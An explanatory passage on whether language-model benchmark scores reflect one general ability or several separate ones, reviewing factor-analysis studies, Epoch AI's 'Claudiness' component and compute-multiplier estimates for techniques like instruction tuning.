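### Inferring abilities from scores

Researchers can't observe these factors directly, so they infer them from how scores rise and fall together. The made-up scores below are for a small and a large model, each with and without instruction tuning.

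| Model | History quiz | Science quiz | Format test | Length test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain | 30 | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Large, plain | 70 | 60 | 30 | 36 |
| Small, tuned | 34 | 32 | 60 | 64 |
| Large, tuned | 74 | 62 | 70 | 72 |

The two quizzes are almost perfectly correlated, and so are the two instruction tests. The correlation between a quiz and an instruction test is only about 0.3. Factor analysis tries to explain such a pattern with as few factors as possible. Its basic equation is

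$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ lists a model's scores, $f$ its factors, $L$ the loadings of each test on each factor, and $e$ the part of each score that is specific to that test, including random error. Two factors are enough here. One follows the size of the model and affects mostly the quizzes, and the other follows tuning and affects mostly the instruction tests.

Principal component analysis is a related method without the error term. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If all four tests count equally, the first component of the table captures 65% of the variance and the second 35%.

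The scores were built from size and tuning, which are unrelated in this table. The first component is an average of the two, yet it has a loading of about 0.8 on every test, as a general ability would. A large first component with positive loadings on every test is therefore weak evidence of a single underlying ability.

### Results for real models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to HELM, a large collection of language tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) calculated principal components for models without instruction tuning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores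 = General Capability + Claudiness* covers more recent models and tests.

| Study | Sample | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models from 21 families | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | General factor 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards; models with at least eight scores | First component about half |

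These shares conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different statistical methods and different tests. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, which spreads what the tasks have in common over several factors, whereas principal components can't correlate, so the first one captures as much of the common variation as possible. Ruan and colleagues used mostly standard academic tests, while Epoch AI's data include tests in which a model operates a computer or runs a factory in a video game.

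The smaller components are easier to interpret in some studies than in others. Ruan and colleagues found that the second component emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. They used all three to predict how well models would carry out multi-step tasks as agents. A curve fitted to weaker models predicted GPT-4's score accurately, so a few components are evidently enough for some forecasts.

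Epoch AI found a second component that was only borderline significant, and the remaining components looked like noise. Models score high on the second component if they are good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively weak at understanding video and at the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It may have more to do with Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents than with any natural division between abilities.

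Epoch AI also had to fill in many missing scores using results from the five most similar models. This probably makes models look more alike than they are and could hide smaller components.

### Why a large first component settles little

Language models differ enormously in training compute, and more compute raises nearly all scores, which alone can produce a dominant first component. Suppose the training compute of the models in the two-factor example has a standard deviation of one power of ten, and a random half of the models use the technique. The correlation between the two tests is then 0.60, and the first component captures 80% of the variance, as in the study by Ruan and colleagues. The multipliers are still 2.2× and 7,900×. With a standard deviation of two powers of ten, the first component would capture 89% of the variance, and the multipliers would be the same.

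Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a similar warning about real data. The median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. It is nearly as high between categories such as mathematics and coding (0.68) as within them (0.79), although the page is inconsistent about which figure is which. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test, and its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Benchmarks that cover only recent models can disagree more.

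A better test is to remove the effect of compute and examine the remaining differences between models, though counting the factors behind those differences isn't enough to determine whether multipliers will differ. In the two-factor example, models with equal compute differ only in whether they use the technique, so a single factor explains all the remaining variation. The multipliers still differ because the technique raises the instruction score about 4.5 times as much as the knowledge score, while compute raises the instruction score only 0.4 times as much as the knowledge score.

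Even if benchmarks measured only one ability, models trained with equal compute could score differently, because some developers use compute more efficiently. But those differences would vary across benchmarks in the same proportions as the gains from extra compute. To tell whether benchmarks measure more than one ability, researchers therefore have to compare how scores differ at equal compute with how they change as compute increases.

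### Removing model size

Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured by the number of weights, from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 of the BBH tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. To do this, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each task's scores and calculated how far each model's score was above or below it.

The correction lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated. The first component shrank by about a fifth. A comparison with random data suggested five factors before the correction and six after it, though the sixth was marginal.

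Much of the variation the scores share therefore remains after controlling for model size, but it may not reflect a general ability. Size is only a rough substitute for compute, because some small models were trained on far more text than larger ones. Hugging Face also presented every BBH task as multiple choice, so training on questions with lettered options could raise all 19 scores together.

The negative correlations are some evidence of separate abilities, because a single ability that helped with every task would produce only positive correlations, apart from error. But we can't learn much from these tasks about the largest differences between published multipliers, because none of the tasks mainly tests following instructions or recalling obscure facts.

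Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities. The largest factor in an ordinary factor analysis of the BBH scores explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The two largest factors in the proposed model explained 41% and 36%.

The thesis's own comparisons suggest that the change of scale by itself split the dominant factor. When Kearns converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and S-shaped curves, but left size out, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%. The number of abilities a study finds can thus depend on how it treats scores near a test's floor or ceiling.

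Model size accounted for only about 25% of the differences between models on the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. The rest could come from longer training, better training text, training aimed at the tests, or random error.

### Comparing instruction tuning with size

The study by Burnell and colleagues is small, but it includes models of the same size with and without instruction tuning. Its three factors represent comprehension, text prediction and reasoning. Model size correlated positively with all three, at 0.70 for comprehension and about 0.5 for the other two. Instruction tuning correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) but negatively with text prediction (−0.50). The negative correlation is unsurprising, since instruction tuning trains a model for a different task.

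The published factor scores allow a closer comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. OpenAI sold each in four sizes, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. The first row below shows the effect of size alone, and the other rows show the difference between GPT-3 and the tuned InstructGPT at each size.

| Comparison | Comprehension | Text prediction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Davinci instead of plain Ada | +2.91 | +0.64 | +0.55 |
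| Tuned instead of plain Ada | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| Tuned instead of plain Babbage | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| Tuned instead of plain Curie | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| Tuned instead of plain Davinci | +0.35 | +0.32 | +3.13 |

(The last row uses the earlier of the two tuned Davinci models.)

A larger model mainly improved comprehension, while tuning the largest model mainly improved reasoning. Burnell and colleagues list Davinci as 65 times the size of Ada, and both saw the same amount of text. Tuning Davinci was therefore worth about 1.7 times the compute on comprehension:

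$$65^{0.35/2.91} \approx 1.7$$

The same calculation for reasoning gives about 20 billion. That figure depends on far too much extrapolation to use, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technique works like extra compute.

The table also shows a weakness in the two-factor example, which assumes that the technique has a fixed effect on each factor. Tuning did not improve reasoning in the three smaller models. A technique's effect on an ability can depend on how capable the model already is, so its multiplier would vary with scale as well as with the benchmark.

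Two tuned Davinci models largely determine the reasoning factor, because they scored 3.1 and 3.6 on it and no other model scored above 1.1. Three factors also fit the scores of the 29 models poorly by the usual statistical standards, although a second method designed for small samples found similar factors. TruthfulQA and a test of recognising toxic comments also load highly on the "reasoning" factor, so it may partly measure skill at answering in the form a question requires.

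### One capability score for every benchmark

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead assumes a single ability. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ (not compute, in this equation) and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The researchers fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so a common scale is useful for comparing models tested on different benchmarks.

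One number per model predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the curve explained 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions suggest that developers specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, where Google's Gemini models exceeded their predicted scores.

To estimate efficiency gains, the researchers fitted

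$$C_m = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ now measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. The researchers estimated $k$ from baseline families, but they had enough data for only three, all from Meta.

| Family used for the slope | $k$ | Efficiency gain per year | 95% confidence interval |
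|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The central estimate is about 6× a year, based on the average slope of the three model families. Estimates range from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. Much of this spread comes from Llama 3.1, whose capability rose less with compute than that of the other two families. The researchers could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 estimate less.

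Fitting one slope to all models instead gave 2.7× a year for the most capable models, but this slope is probably too steep because newer models have better algorithms. Looking directly for later models that reached the same capability with less compute gave rates from 2× to 400×.

The estimates in this range vary because the slope is uncertain and because researchers can define the leading models in different ways. None of the variation comes from differences between benchmarks, because with a single capability score, a given improvement has the same multiplier on every test, as the proof showed.

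The 6× yearly gain is also an average over the skills that the chosen benchmarks measure. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence on the capability scores, even if the questions stayed the same. A collection with more agent tasks and fewer mathematics tests could therefore give a different figure.

The paper includes one check on whether developers' priorities affect the result. It compared capability scores from benchmarks that leading developers report with scores from benchmarks they don't. The scores were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. The researchers describe this as a small difference, about a sixth of a year's progress. At the average slope, however, it corresponds to

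$$e^{0.12/0.168} \approx 2.0$$

or twice the training compute.

### One ability or many investments

Predicting the effect of a new technique requires knowing why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on them at the same time.

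Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one ability governs them all or the abilities are separate, but compute multipliers should differ. If there is one ability, a technique that raises the score on one test should have the same compute multiplier on the others. If abilities are separate, as in the contingent world, each technique should help with the abilities its developers targeted. The results for InstructGPT and phi-1 look more like the contingent world, although both are extreme cases of training for a particular purpose.

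Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, because work on coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more persuasive. That spending isn't conclusive evidence either, since specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks.

Differences in how well models are prepared for tests can make abilities look more separate than they are. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings were inconsistent at first, but agreed much better after the researchers used reinforcement learning to adapt each model to the tests. The paper also reports that earlier researchers got similar results by fine-tuning every model on training data for the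 test. Some of the apparent difference between the two tests evidently came from differences in how familiar the models were with them.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they were not trained for and checking whether the scores follow general capability. Outsiders can't easily choose such a task, because they don't know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice.

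Developers could run a more direct experiment by training a baseline family of models at several levels of compute, applying various techniques to it, and testing every model on the same benchmarks. If each technique raised scores in the same proportions across benchmarks as compute did, one multiplier per technique would be enough to describe its gain. Public leaderboards can't provide this comparison because the models on them differ in compute, training data and preparation all at once.
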